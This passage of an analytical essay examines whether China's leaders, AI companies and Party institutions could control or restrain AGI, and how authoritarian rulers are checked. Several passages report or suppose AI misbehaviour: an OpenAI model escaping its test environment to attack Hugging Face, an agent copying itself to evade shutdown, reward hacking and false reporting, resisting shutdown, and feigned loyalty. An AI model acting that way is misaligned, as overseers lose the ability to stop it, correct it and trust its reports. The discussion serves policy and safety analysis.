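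Finally, officials can act against founders personally, even after the founders have moved their company's headquarters abroad and sold it to a foreign owner. In March 2026 the NDRC summoned Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, the founders of the AI-agent company Manus, and told them they could not leave China. No one had charged them with anything, according to The Straits Times's *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*. They had already moved their headquarters to Singapore and sold the company to Meta for $2 billion. In April the NDRC ordered the parties to cancel the completed sale. A person briefed on the decision thought it was mostly a warning, since a finished deal is hard to undo, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. But by August Manus was leaving Meta, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *'Independent company':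 Manus leaves Meta after China block*.

Apart from procurement, these instruments mostly let officials reward, delay or block a company, which then has to guess what they want. If officials wanted a model to obey the leader's office, they could order its developer to write that into the specification, much as existing rules dictate political content. If the developer refused, officials could use these instruments to press it to comply.

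### What companies can use to resist

DeepSeek's researchers are so scarce that losing some of them affected the company's ownership. CIW reports that Liang stopped refusing outside money because rivals were hiring his staff. Luo Fuli, who worked on DeepSeek's V3 model, went to Xiaomi, Guo Daya to ByteDance for much higher pay, and Wang Bingxuan to Tencent. A formal valuation let Liang offer the remaining researchers share options with a known price.

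Such researchers face limits on travel outside China, but they can still change companies within it. If officials imposed an objective that researchers disliked, the best of them could move to a rival, unless the rival had been given the same order. No one seems to have left DeepSeek over a political objective, though. The reported departures look like the usual result of rivals offering higher pay.

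Companies also know things about their own models that officials don't. Suppose a ministry told DeepSeek to make a model put the leader's instructions ahead of the law. Liang could reply that this would take six months and damage the model's ability to write code, and few officials could tell whether he was right. The ministry could ask Alibaba for a second opinion, but Alibaba's engineers might not know how DeepSeek's model would respond to the change.

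DeepSeek found it easier to keep its distance from the state because its parent, High-Flyer, had paid for everything until 2026 (Dina 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). Few other developers have a parent that can do this, and Graylin and colleagues found that chatbots and general assistants earn little in China. Chinese laboratories earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so cutting off foreign users would hurt companies that Beijing wants to succeed.

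China's new AI export rules may reflect companies' influence. In the summer of 2026 the commerce ministry talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. The October draft is milder, since foreigners could still use even controlled models through websites, apps and online interfaces (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). A social media account linked to state television promised that companies could carry on selling "as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). The companies may have talked the ministry out of stricter rules, or the ministry may never have intended them, but any concession the companies won concerned sales rather than what the models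 are for.

Once a company has published a model's weights, neither the company nor the state can recall them. The October draft exempts technology already in the public domain, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Xi recommitted China to open source in a July 2026 speech. In DigiChina's forum on the speech, Kendra Schaefer mentions two reasons companies may not be able to keep releasing their models: larger models cost more to train, so companies need to earn more from them, and more powerful models are riskier to release.

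Published weights let outsiders run a model in their own way, but they give the company no say over the next model. A ruler would also be unlikely to publish the weights of an AGI he meant to keep for his own office.

### Whether the companies' pursuit of AGI came from the state

DeepSeek began pursuing AGI before China's leaders paid the company any attention. High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou, announced in April 2023 that it would set up an organisation to work on AGI, and Liang founded DeepSeek that year with the fund's money. Officials already used the term, but there is no sign that official plans prompted the fund to build language models. Liang seems to have kept his aim after outside investors arrived. Jiang reports that Liang told them in May 2026 that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent.

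Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, also started his company in 2023 with AGI as its goal. Moonshot's clearest link with the state is the timing of its Kimi K3 launch, which it announced in July 2026 as Xi prepared to address the World AI Conference in Shanghai. DigiChina called the release "seemingly coordinated", but the date is the only public evidence of that, and any Chinese AI company would want to launch a model while the whole industry was watching.

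Alibaba's case looks more political. In February 2025 Xi met leading entrepreneurs, with Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, in the front row. Three days later the company's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors that AGI was its primary objective. That September, a month after the State Council issued its AI+ programme, Wu called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. The Jamestown Foundation cites this as a sign that the party-state now regards general intelligence as attainable and necessary.

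But Wu was speaking for Alibaba, and he went much further than the AI+ text, which doesn't set superintelligence as a goal. Alibaba also rents out computing power, so it profits if customers believe that models will keep growing. Official approval probably made Wu's ambition safer to announce, but Alibaba's commercial interest is enough to explain it.

So DeepSeek and Moonshot were ahead of national policy, while Alibaba announced its goal after policy had become favourable. The state and the companies can also use the same term but want different things. According to Graylin and colleagues, Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. A ministry that wants productive factories could willingly fund that. But the definition does not specify whom such a system would obey, and a founder who is free to pursue AGI may not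 get to decide.

### The technology crackdown

Some people see private ownership as a check on a ruler because they expect owners with their own money and expertise to be able to refuse him. The Chinese government's crackdown on the country's richest technology companies between 2020 and 2022 was a test of this claim.

In October 2020 Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later they halted a share sale of more than $34 billion by Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate. In 2021 the government fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores days after it listed in New York, and banned for-profit tutoring of children in school subjects. The economist Arthur Kroeber told Patel in *Why China's manufacturing economy is dominating* that internet companies had previously operated for about 20 years with little regulation apart from censorship.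 Now officials told them which kinds of business they could pursue. Kroeber says the officials were worried about financial risk, social stability and the Party's own power.

The owners complied with the orders, even though their companies had hundreds of millions of users and knew their technology far better than the regulators did. Ma largely withdrew from public life and gave up control of Ant in January 2023, and Didi left the New York exchange.

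The later reversal is better evidence for the claim. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese regulators softened their draft rules for generative AI. Ma and Liang attended Xi's 2025 meeting with entrepreneurs, and a law to protect private companies took effect that May. But ChatGPT can't have started the reversal, because the Politburo had already promised in April 2022 to end the campaign, when COVID lockdowns were damaging the economy. The American lead in AI probably gave China's leaders another reason to continue the reversal.

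In either case, Xi treated private companies better because he needed something they could provide. That need gave them some influence, but it took about a year and a half to work, and it improved conditions for the whole industry without giving any owner the right to refuse an order. It would be of little use against a leader who needed a company's help for a few days to arrest his rivals.

The owners would also have less reason to resist an order about a model's loyalty than they had to resist the crackdown, which they obeyed even though it cost them whole lines of business. Changing whom a model for the leader's office obeys might cost a company almost nothing. Having seen what happened to Ma over a speech, an owner would know that refusing meant risking everything for a principle.

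Private companies could still slow a ruler down. The crackdown suggests that Xi was concerned enough about their independent power to give up a good deal of economic growth to reduce it. He will have further opportunities to use the same methods. The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has hired a broker to prepare for a possible listing in Shanghai. The listing would need the kind of official approval that Ant lost.

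### China, Russia and the Gulf

Russia's best-known AI developer is Sber, the country's largest bank and the maker of GigaChat. The government controls it by owning half its shares plus one. Its chief executive, Herman Gref, was once Putin's economics minister, and the finance minister, Anton Siluanov, became chairman of its supervisory board in 2020.

In the Gulf, members of ruling families chair the main AI companies. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and the president's brother, chairs G42 in Abu Dhabi. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who runs the Saudi government, chairs Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns.

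Suppose the ruler in each country tells the company to make its most capable model put his instructions ahead of the law.

| Company | Who would give the manager the order | Who could replace him | What he could use to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | A ministry or regulator | No outside shareholder, though officials could force him out | His own money and votes, his staff and his technical knowledge |
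| Sber | A minister, or Putin himself | The state, as majority owner | His technical knowledge and his long relationship with Putin |
| G42 or Humain | The chairman | The chairman | His technical knowledge and conditions set by foreign suppliers |

Liang would have the most room to resist. He could say that the change was premature, or carry it out slowly and badly, and no investor could dismiss him for it. But if he refused openly, officials could stop him travelling, withhold chips or open an investigation. According to InternetUA, the internet regulator was already investigating in September 2026 whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' requests to Anthropic's Claude.

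Gref could argue with Putin in private, but the state could lawfully replace him if he lost the argument. Private owners in Russia have not had much more protection. Yandex, the country's leading search company, had to follow rules about which news sources it could show. In 2022 it sold its news service to VK, a company with state-linked owners, and in 2024 its Dutch parent sold the rest of the Russian business to local investors. The sales freed the original owners from the government's demands but left the services with people more likely to obey.

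In the Gulf companies, a manager who refused his chairman would be refusing a member of the ruling family. A ruler might find foreign suppliers harder to ignore. G42 depends on American chips, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024 and took a board seat. But the American government's conditions have mainly been about keeping technology away from China, so they would probably not stop a ruler from using a model against his own ministers.

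Tahnoon, the chairman of G42, might be better placed to refuse an order than any manager. He oversees security agencies and large state investment funds as well as AI companies, so his brother, the UAE's president, would find it much harder to replace him than Xi would to replace Liang. Any check would then come from the division of power within the ruling family, and the company's legal form would matter very little. Humain lacks even that protection, because its chairman, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, would be giving the order.

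## Keeping AI under control: political control and technical safety

A ruler who controlled every company would still have to control the AI itself. Chinese officials say that AI must be "controllable" (*kekong*), but they use the word to mean at least four different things.

### Four meanings of "controllable"

In Chinese AI policy, "controllable" often refers to the Party's control over the people who use AI. Wang describes control of information as a core design requirement of that policy, and the pass marks in the 2025 safety standard are one way of imposing this control. "Controllable" can also mean secure against outsiders, such as hackers who steal a model or tamper with its training data, or it can mean independent of foreign suppliers. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China should build an "independent and controllable" system of AI hardware and software, starting with high-end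 chips.

Finally, it can mean human control over the system itself, so that people can correct it, limit it or switch it off. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies warns that officials use "control" to mean widely varying things. Officials have a clearer word, *shikong*, or "loss of control", for the danger that a system escapes its operators.

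Suppose a province runs its welfare payments with an AI agent trained on Huawei chips. The agent never mentions Tiananmen, and no hacker has broken into it. An official could truthfully tell Beijing that it is controllable. If the agent then copied itself to another server when engineers tried to shut it down, humans would have lost control of it, and the political, security and supply checks would not have revealed the risk.

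### What Ding and Xi have said

Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's science commission, spoke about AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. As Victor Shih paraphrased him to Patel, Ding said that China should invest in AI but could not go all out without knowing what the brakes were.

Brakes could stop a machine that misbehaves or a person who misuses it. Shih thinks the Party is worried mainly about people. He says it is very afraid that somebody, outside the Party or even inside it, will use AI to take its power. On this view, human control of the machine is a means to political control and security against outsiders. The passages of Ding's speech quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) are instead about competition between countries. Ding called this competition reckless and compared the result to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that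 people ignore. MIRI, an American research institute that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, chose its quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, so they are not a fair sample of what Chinese officials say about AI.

A national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025 under the internet regulator's guidance. The framework includes all four senses. It covers illegal content, cyberattacks and foreign governments that cut off supplies, and one of its principles is preventing loss of control. According to China Daily, the International AI Safety Report 2026 highlighted the framework for its guidance on classifying risks and countering them at each stage of a system's life. The framework is only guidance, and companies can't be fined for ignoring it. The committee had moved on to version 3.0 by September 2026.

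Xi raised the subject twice in January 2026. On 20 January he told senior officials that AI was bringing "latent dangers" along with progress, but didn't say what they were. Ten days later he spoke to the Politburo about future industries. In the official summary, published the next day, he asked only for measures to "guard against related risks". When the Party journal *Qiushi* printed the speech about four months later, the full text showed he had named three such risks: technology getting out of control, ethical lapses and misuse of data. He was talking about nuclear fusion, quantum technology and brain-computer interfaces as well as robots, so the remark was not specifically about AI.

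Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), his July speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, called for AI that is "always under human control" and for measures to "forestall loss of control". Arcesati believes this was his first known mention of loss of control as a risk of AI in particular. Here he clearly meant control over the system itself, although he asked for protection against malicious use in the same passage.

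China had already raised the idea in 2023, when its ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that AI must not become a runaway horse and that people must be able to press a stop button. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, thinks leaders talk about safety more now that Chinese models are near the frontier, and leaves open whether the change is partly opportunistic. Xi's July audience was largely foreign, but his call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response repeated, almost word for word, what he had told the Politburo behind closed doors in January. That makes it less likely that he meant the language only for foreigners.

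It is unclear how much Xi worries about a model whose own aims go wrong. Arcesati sees a possible clue in his distinction between "inherent and secondary" risks, because inherent risks would include flaws in a model's design. But his speechwriters may have just borrowed the phrase from Framework 2.0, which sorts risks under the same two Chinese terms, with a third category for risks that arise in use.

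### The argument that a fearful regime would be careful

Some people find the Party's insecurity reassuring. They argue that the Party fears any power that could rival its own, would recognise AGI as one, and can halt companies, so it would stop a dangerous project in time.

Most of the evidence for this argument comes from Shih. He told Patel that the Party would want people in every government agency and company that uses advanced AI who are ready to "put their foot on the brake", and he believes DeepSeek already has such a team. He expects officials to insist that a human check a model's output even if developers have trained it not to produce forbidden content. He contrasts this with the United States, where in his view all but one or two companies are trying to reach AGI as soon as they can.

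The June 2026 LessWrong essay that compared a Chinese victory in the AI race with an American one starts from Shih's interview. Its author argues that the lower your opinion of the Party and its attachment to power, the more you can trust it to deal with a rogue AI, because such a regime would see a data centre full of superhuman minds as something close to an invasion. The author also cites two signs that Beijing will accept slower progress: it has turned down Nvidia chips that its companies could use, and it has publicised court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI.

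Those examples show that Beijing has priorities other than speed. But officials refused the chips to protect domestic suppliers and publicised the rulings to reassure workers. In neither case did the state stop a model because the model itself was dangerous, and the argument requires at least one case where it did.

### Whether it would stop in time

The Party's fear of rivals is the best-supported part of the argument. From 2020, Xi cracked down on companies that were far less threatening than an AGI would be.

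The United States is also a rival, however. Shih says competing with it matters a great deal to Xi personally and that Xi wants to win. In the January speech to the Politburo, published in English as *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (2026), Xi asked for "extraordinary measures" to end China's dependence on foreign technology in priority fields. Suppose he believed that pressing on with AGI carried a 10 per cent risk of losing control of China's own system, and that stopping carried a 30 per cent risk of a permanent American advantage. If he thought either outcome would end Party rule, he would press on out of fear for the Party's power. This may be why Ding spoke about competition between countries at Davos. An agreement that also held the Americans back would make stopping much less frightening.

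China's leaders have heard that AI could become a threat in its own right. Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that summer that people could lose control of self-improving systems, according to the *World AI Conference Recap* by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, has said that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Yao helps lead the association that serves as China's AI safety institute, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that the association's members may be influencing China's leaders.

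Recognising the threat in a particular system would be harder. Party leaders have long experience of ambitious colleagues, who collect allies, money and friends in the military. An AGI might show none of these signs of ambition. It would look like a tool that improved every month, agreed with the leader and identified his enemies. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, points out that an authoritarian state's usual methods don't work on AI agents. The state can't imprison them or frighten them into confessing, and what Veitch calls "machine loyalty" is only a simulation of loyalty.

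A system can obey reliably without feeling loyal, as a lift does, so Veitch's conclusion that authoritarian states will find AI impossible to align with their values doesn't follow. But his point about simulation is a serious problem for the argument from caution. A leader who has spent his career judging people's loyalty would be tempted to judge the system the same way, and a system that was only pretending to be loyal could pass.

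The staff who can shut the system down might also be watching for the wrong thing. Shih's example of a reason to shut it down was Falun Gong material. That is very different from an incident in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped the closed environment in which the company was testing it and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Graylin and colleagues mention that defenders used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, after an American one refused to help. An attack like this consists of computer code and network traffic, so a censor with a list of 10,000 forbidden keywords would see nothing wrong with it.

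Chinese regulators have begun to consider risks beyond content. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report on AI agents by the standards committee. The report proposes "system intervention mechanisms" and limits on what agents may do by themselves, although most of it is about data leaks and similar everyday failures. Guidelines for AI emergencies, described in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, mention the most extreme risks only briefly. If regulators used such documents to train the people responsible for stopping the AI, this objection would be much weaker.

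Beijing can order AI companies to stop work, but this gives it less control than it seems to. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers whose capable models anyone can download. Even if officials ordered all seven to stop work, existing copies of their models would keep running. Companies that train their best models on Nvidia chips abroad would have to pass the order on to a foreign data centre. A closed project inside China would be easier to stop, unless it belonged to the leader's own office, because the people responsible for stopping it would then work for the leader who wanted it to continue.

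The early weeks of COVID are a useful test of whether the state would act in time. On 3 January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness. On 23 January, the government sealed off the city of 11 million people. Few other governments could have done that, but the lockdown came almost three weeks after local officials had silenced a correct warning. Engineers who found a dangerous fault in a prized model would have the same reasons to keep quiet as Li's superiors did, and the dictator's dilemma would be at its worst if the leader had staked his reputation on the project. The LessWrong essay raises the same worry and mentions Chernobyl. It says that a whistleblower in China has to speak "up" rather than "out", which helps only if someone above is willing to listen.

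A fearful regime would therefore probably act quickly against an AI that embarrassed it in public or that a rival had captured. That fear offers much less protection against a system that fails quietly while its reports stay good, the case that worries safety researchers most.

### What Chinese laboratories do about safety

Developers are most likely to notice a quiet failure. At the Shanghai conference in July, Alvin Wang Graylin found that leading Chinese laboratories mostly treated safety as compliance with rules that were mostly about content. Contacts close to the regulators told him that in practice "safety" meant security and control of information. Loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities. Several people argued that American chip restrictions made this worse, because a laboratory short of computing power will test less thoroughly. The argument is plausible,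 though they have an obvious interest in making it.

Paul Triolo attended the same conference and came away more hopeful. In the same collection by Graylin and colleagues, he describes a major change in thinking within a year. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Graylin was describing companies and regulators, while Triolo's best examples come from research institutes.

The most important of these is the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. It trains large models, so its staff know how to examine a model's internal activity as well as its answers. Its OpenCompass system runs hundreds of tests, and its director, Zhou Bowen, presented a plan for checking how agents behave and use tools throughout their development. But Triolo found little public evidence that the lab can legally demand to see a company's model before release, or that a bad result would affect whether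 a regulator approves the model. The lab's own models also compete with the ones it might judge. If it found that DeepSeek's next model resisted shutdown, it could publish a paper but not stop the launch.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's testing institute, is closer to the state. Its head, Yu Xiaohui, gave the lecture at the January Politburo session where Xi mentioned technology getting out of control. Eleven days later, the institute released a new set of safety tests that covers deception and loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. In an earlier round, in July 2025, it tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and rated nine as medium risk and only four as lower risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The institute has anonymised most of its published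 results, which spares the companies embarrassment but leaves customers unable to choose the safer model.

Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* recorded several steps that companies took on their own between September and October 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, Moonshot limited how much Kimi can help with hacking, and ByteDance created a safety department. DeepSeek has worked on "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task.

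Moonshot's restrictions guard against misuse by a model's users, and a staged release mostly does the same. Only DeepSeek's work clearly concerns how the system itself behaves. Reward hacking matters a good deal for political uses, because an agent that learns to satisfy its graders without doing the task could also learn to report that a province is calm without having calmed it. Concordia AI, which monitors leading models, found the same imbalance in early 2026, with safeguards against misuse improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold.

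Seventeen Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that the Western developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published fuller safety frameworks, which set out the dangers each company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It adds that these frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. A Chinese company that copied one would have a better list of tests but might still not know who had the authority to stop a launch.

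None of this is close to what an AGI would need. Zeng Yi, another leader of China's safety association, said in April 2026 that there was no practical way to keep a superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. Laboratories in other countries lack such a method too.

### Safe for whom

If the project built an AGI that did exactly what its operator asked, admitted its mistakes and stopped when told to, the danger Xi described in July would be much smaller. But the same system would also draw up a list of disloyal ministers if asked, without hesitating or warning them. A human police chief given that order might delay, leak it or ask for it in writing. Xi's phrase "always under human control" doesn't specify which humans, so a system that obeyed one man would satisfy it.

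Most research on controlling AI can serve both technical safety and political control. A test that catches a model deceiving its operator also catches a model hiding a dissident from the police. An unreliable AGI would restrain a despot somewhat, since he could hardly trust it with his survival, but it would be a terrible safeguard because its failures would be as likely to hurt the public as to hurt him.

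"Control" can mean that an AI system accepts being stopped or that it carries out orders, and developers can separate the two. They could train a system that always lets its operators switch it off but refuses to help with certain acts, such as arresting members of the Central Committee against party rules. Anthropic's constitution for Claude takes roughly this approach, under which the model may decline to take part in something but should not resist correction or shutdown. This sacrifices very little safety, because a system that refuses and then does nothing is not out of control.

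An AI's refusal would protect the leader's colleagues only for a time, because anyone who can switch a system off and retrain it can train the refusal out of it, perhaps within weeks. Much would therefore depend on whom the people with this control answered to. If they reported only to Xi's office, better technical controls would make him more powerful, but if they also answered to the Central Committee, they could use those controls to stop him.

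## How authoritarian leaders have been checked without AI

The Central Committee has the formal power to remove a Chinese leader from his party posts, whether or not he controls an AGI. But in practice, authoritarian leaders have lost power when people close to them had the means to act and thought the risk was worth taking.

### Checks, advice, delay and rules

A check makes an action impossible for the leader or leaves him worse off for taking it. If a leader orders the arrest of three Politburo members against party rules, an aide may tell him it is a mistake, the police ministry may spend two weeks on the paperwork, and a party lawyer may point out that the Central Committee has to vote. He can overrule the aide, wait for the paperwork and ignore the lawyer, so none of them has checked him. But if the commander of the capital garrison refuses to send troops and no other unit will go,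 the arrests can't happen and the leader has been checked. He is also checked if he drops the idea because he expects the rest of the Politburo to depose him for it, although outsiders wouldn't see this happen.

Delay and rules can sometimes check a leader. Two weeks of paperwork would matter a great deal if the Central Committee were meeting in ten days. A rule matters if enough powerful people would treat breaking it as a signal to act together.

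Xi often has trouble with officials' delay. In a speech published in October 2026, he admitted that officials fail to apply some directives or apply them wrongly, and he denounced those who profess loyalty while doing as they please. Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026) reports the speech and quotes researchers at the Asia Society who warn against confusing Xi's dominance with omnipotence. But such delay, like the ministries' bargaining, wouldn't stop Xi from arresting a general.

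### Why a ruler's promises need a threat behind them

In a power-sharing arrangement, a ruler gives other powerful people offices, income or a say in decisions in return for support. *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2023), a review of the research, sets a stricter test, which requires the ruler to share the benefits of office and also to shift enough power to his partners that breaking the deal would hurt him. Many Saudi citizens receive well-paid public jobs in return for staying out of politics, but this arrangement fails the test because the citizens have no way to punish a king who takes the jobs away.

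An example with invented numbers shows why the threat of a coup matters. Suppose a group of generals values power at 100, a failed coup would leave them 20 worse off, and a coup would succeed with probability 0.3. Trying is then worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 20 = 16 to them on average, so the ruler must give them at least 16 to keep them loyal. If the probability is only 0.1, trying is worth 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 20 = −8, and the ruler needn't give them anything to keep them loyal. The generals expect to lose from a coup whenever its chance of success is below one in six.

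Now the ruler offers to pay the 16 in four yearly instalments of 4. During the first year he replaces the generals' friends in the capital with his own, which cuts the generals' chance of success to 0.1, and he stops paying with 12 still owed. The generals can see this coming, so they have reason to strike while their chance is still 0.3. To make his promise credible, the ruler has to leave them something that preserves that chance, such as command of the troops near his palace.

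The generals could also use those troops to overthrow him even if he had kept his promises. If commanding the troops raised their chance of success to 0.4, a coup would be worth 28 to them, and he would have to offer them correspondingly more to prevent one. Meng and colleagues conclude that sharing power can make a ruler either safer or less safe.

A ruler could offer a say in decisions instead of troops, for example through a legislature, a party committee or a court. Meng and colleagues argue that where institutions are weak, nobody believes this offer because the ruler can easily close the legislature or pack the court. Sudan's generals promised in 2019 to hold elections within 39 months, but seized full power in October 2021.

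Even a weak institution, with no soldiers of its own, can help a ruler's allies coordinate against him. In a model by the economist Roger Myerson, a ruler depends on agents who can talk to one another in a court or parliament. Because they meet there, they all learn when he cheats one of them and can withdraw their support together.

Allies can also punish a ruler by leaving with their money or skills. Meng and colleagues cite research that found better enforcement of the law in parts of China dominated by foreign investors, who could take their assets elsewhere. Beijing's travel limits on AI researchers weaken the researchers' threat to leave.

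Even a ruler who could protect himself by sharing power may prefer to keep it all and accept the risk of being overthrown. Sharing would reduce his income and control for as long as he rules, whereas an overthrow may be many years away.

### Soldiers who stand aside

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, a problem known as the guardianship dilemma. Rulers often respond by dividing the force. Saudi kings long kept a National Guard separate from the regular army, with different princes in charge. In November 2017 Mohammed bin Salman, who was already defence minister, had the prince who ran the guard dismissed and detained. After that, the division no longer protected anyone from him.

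In older versions of the theory, rulers keep their armies weak until they face a serious outside enemy, and then accept a greater risk of a coup. Jack Paine revised this in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022) by pointing out that soldiers can also be disloyal by staying in barracks when a crowd or a rebel army tries to overthrow the ruler. A competent army can often expect to survive a change of regime, so its officers have little reason to fight for the old one. On Paine's account, rulers should therefore favour competence only when their opponents would destroy the officers too.

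Egypt's generals declined to crush the protests in Cairo in February 2011. President Hosni Mubarak fell and the generals kept their power, much as Paine's theory would predict. Standing aside was also safer for them than a coup, because a general who does nothing can claim to be waiting for orders. Soldiers can check a leader this way only while the leader needs them, and automated forces could remove that need.

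Officers can check a leader by refusing orders only if many of them refuse at once. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army near Beijing, refused to lead his troops into the capital to enforce martial law. This didn't check Deng Xiaoping, because Xu's superiors replaced him and the troops went in under other officers. A military court sent Xu to prison for five years.

### Deputies who could take over

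A ruler can reduce the danger of treason by choosing deputies who are unlikely to succeed at it. In 2011, Egorov and Sonin built the first formal model of this trade-off between loyalty and competence. In their model, a capable deputy can judge which plots against the ruler would work, so he knows when betrayal would benefit him. A mediocre deputy stays loyal partly because he can't tell. Weak rulers therefore choose less competent deputies to make themselves safer.

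Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* previews a newer theory in which the deputy himself may try to seize power and the ruler can choose to have no deputy. A ruler who doubts he could win such a contest goes without a deputy, as Idi Amin did in Uganda. Most rulers who appoint a deputy choose someone neither incompetent nor brilliant. Gehlbach's example is Vyacheslav Molotov, who served Stalin for decades but was less brilliant than Trotsky. A very able ruler can risk appointing a very able deputy, as Kemal Atatürk did with İsmet İnönü in Turkey. These examples illustrate the theory but don't test it, because nobody has an independent measure of a dictator's competence.

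Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's science commission, has the kind of career that would suit a cautious ruler. According to Gazeta Prawna's *Xi Jinping dożywotnim przywódcą Chin?*, he was Xi's personal secretary for years and had never run a province, which by custom would have ruled him out as a future leader. We can infer from this that he has few followers of his own, but not that he lacks ability.

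### Allies who wait for one another

One argument from 2026 is that having many powerful allies around a ruler may weaken the checks on him. All of them gain if somebody stops him from taking more power, but whoever confronts him bears the risk alone. Each is therefore tempted to leave the job to somebody else, which economists call free-riding.

In a simple version of the problem, one objector is enough to stop the ruler. Every ally gains 30 if he is stopped, but whoever objects loses 20. A single ally would object, for a net gain of 10. With two allies, each hopes that the other will act. In the standard solution, each objects with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between objecting and staying silent, and the chance that nobody objects is (20/30)², or about 44 per cent. With ten allies it rises to about 64 per cent. These numbers are again invented, and a real ruler would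 be harder to stop, but they illustrate how adding allies can make it more likely that nobody objects.

The evidence for the argument comes from autocracies since 1946, with resistance measured by coup attempts in which insiders wanted to replace the leader but keep the regime. Soldiers attempted fewer of these coups where the ruling party was stronger, and party figures attempted fewer where the army was stronger. Armies that rely on tanks and armoured vehicles find coups harder to carry out, and party figures were somewhat more likely to attempt one in countries with such armies, which makes sense if they had stopped expecting the generals to do it.

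This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. An ally who stays quiet may be content with the leader, though the analysis is meant to account for that. He may also fear that his rivals would side with the leader against him, which would produce nearly the same pattern. Either explanation makes it less likely that China's elite would restrain its leader. The Central Committee has 205 full members, and each could reasonably wait for others to act.

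### How dictators lose office

Coups are the most common way for autocrats to lose power, but most autocrats leave office in other ways. According to *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, the political scientists Erica Frantz and Elizabeth Stein found that coups account for about a third of all exits in autocracies. Svolik's figure for coups is much higher because he left out rulers who died of natural causes, retired or handed power to a chosen heir.

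A dictator's death has seldom ended the regime either. Of the 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, about nine in ten left a regime that survived them.

Leaders' attempts to take more power have succeeded more often than attempts to remove them. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* cites a count of 106 "autocoups" between 1945 and 2020, in which a sitting leader tried to extend his rule or powers illegally. Of these, 86 succeeded, while about half of all coup attempts since 1946 failed. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because both leaders and plotters mostly act when they think they will win. Still, a leader already controls the guards, the budget and appointments, while his opponents have to gather their resources in secret.

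A failed attempt can also leave the leader stronger. After officers tried and failed to overthrow Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in July 2016, Turkey's government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees.

Ruling parties restrain leaders less often than their number suggests. Meng (2019), in *Ruling Parties in Authoritarian Regimes*, examined dictatorships from 1946 to 2008 and found that most ruling parties did not survive their founding leader's death or departure. In Guinea, soldiers seized power within days of President Sékou Touré's death in 1984 and dissolved a party that had looked all-powerful. In Tanzania, rules on terms and succession limited the president. Its founding leader, Julius Nyerere, stepped down in 1985, and his party still governs.

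Parties that existed before they took power tend to be stronger than those a president creates for himself. The Chinese Communist Party counts as strong because it was 28 years old when it won power and it outlived Mao. But a party can outlive a leader without having restrained him. The party survived Mao partly because his colleagues outlived him, and they had done little to stop him while he was alive.

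Rules about succession can help the leader as well as his colleagues. Frantz and Stein (2017) found in *Countering Coups* that such rules protect dictators from coup attempts, because an ambitious minister who expects to become leader has more to gain by waiting than by plotting. A leader who abolishes the rules can stay in office longer but loses some of that protection.

### Khrushchev's removal in 1964

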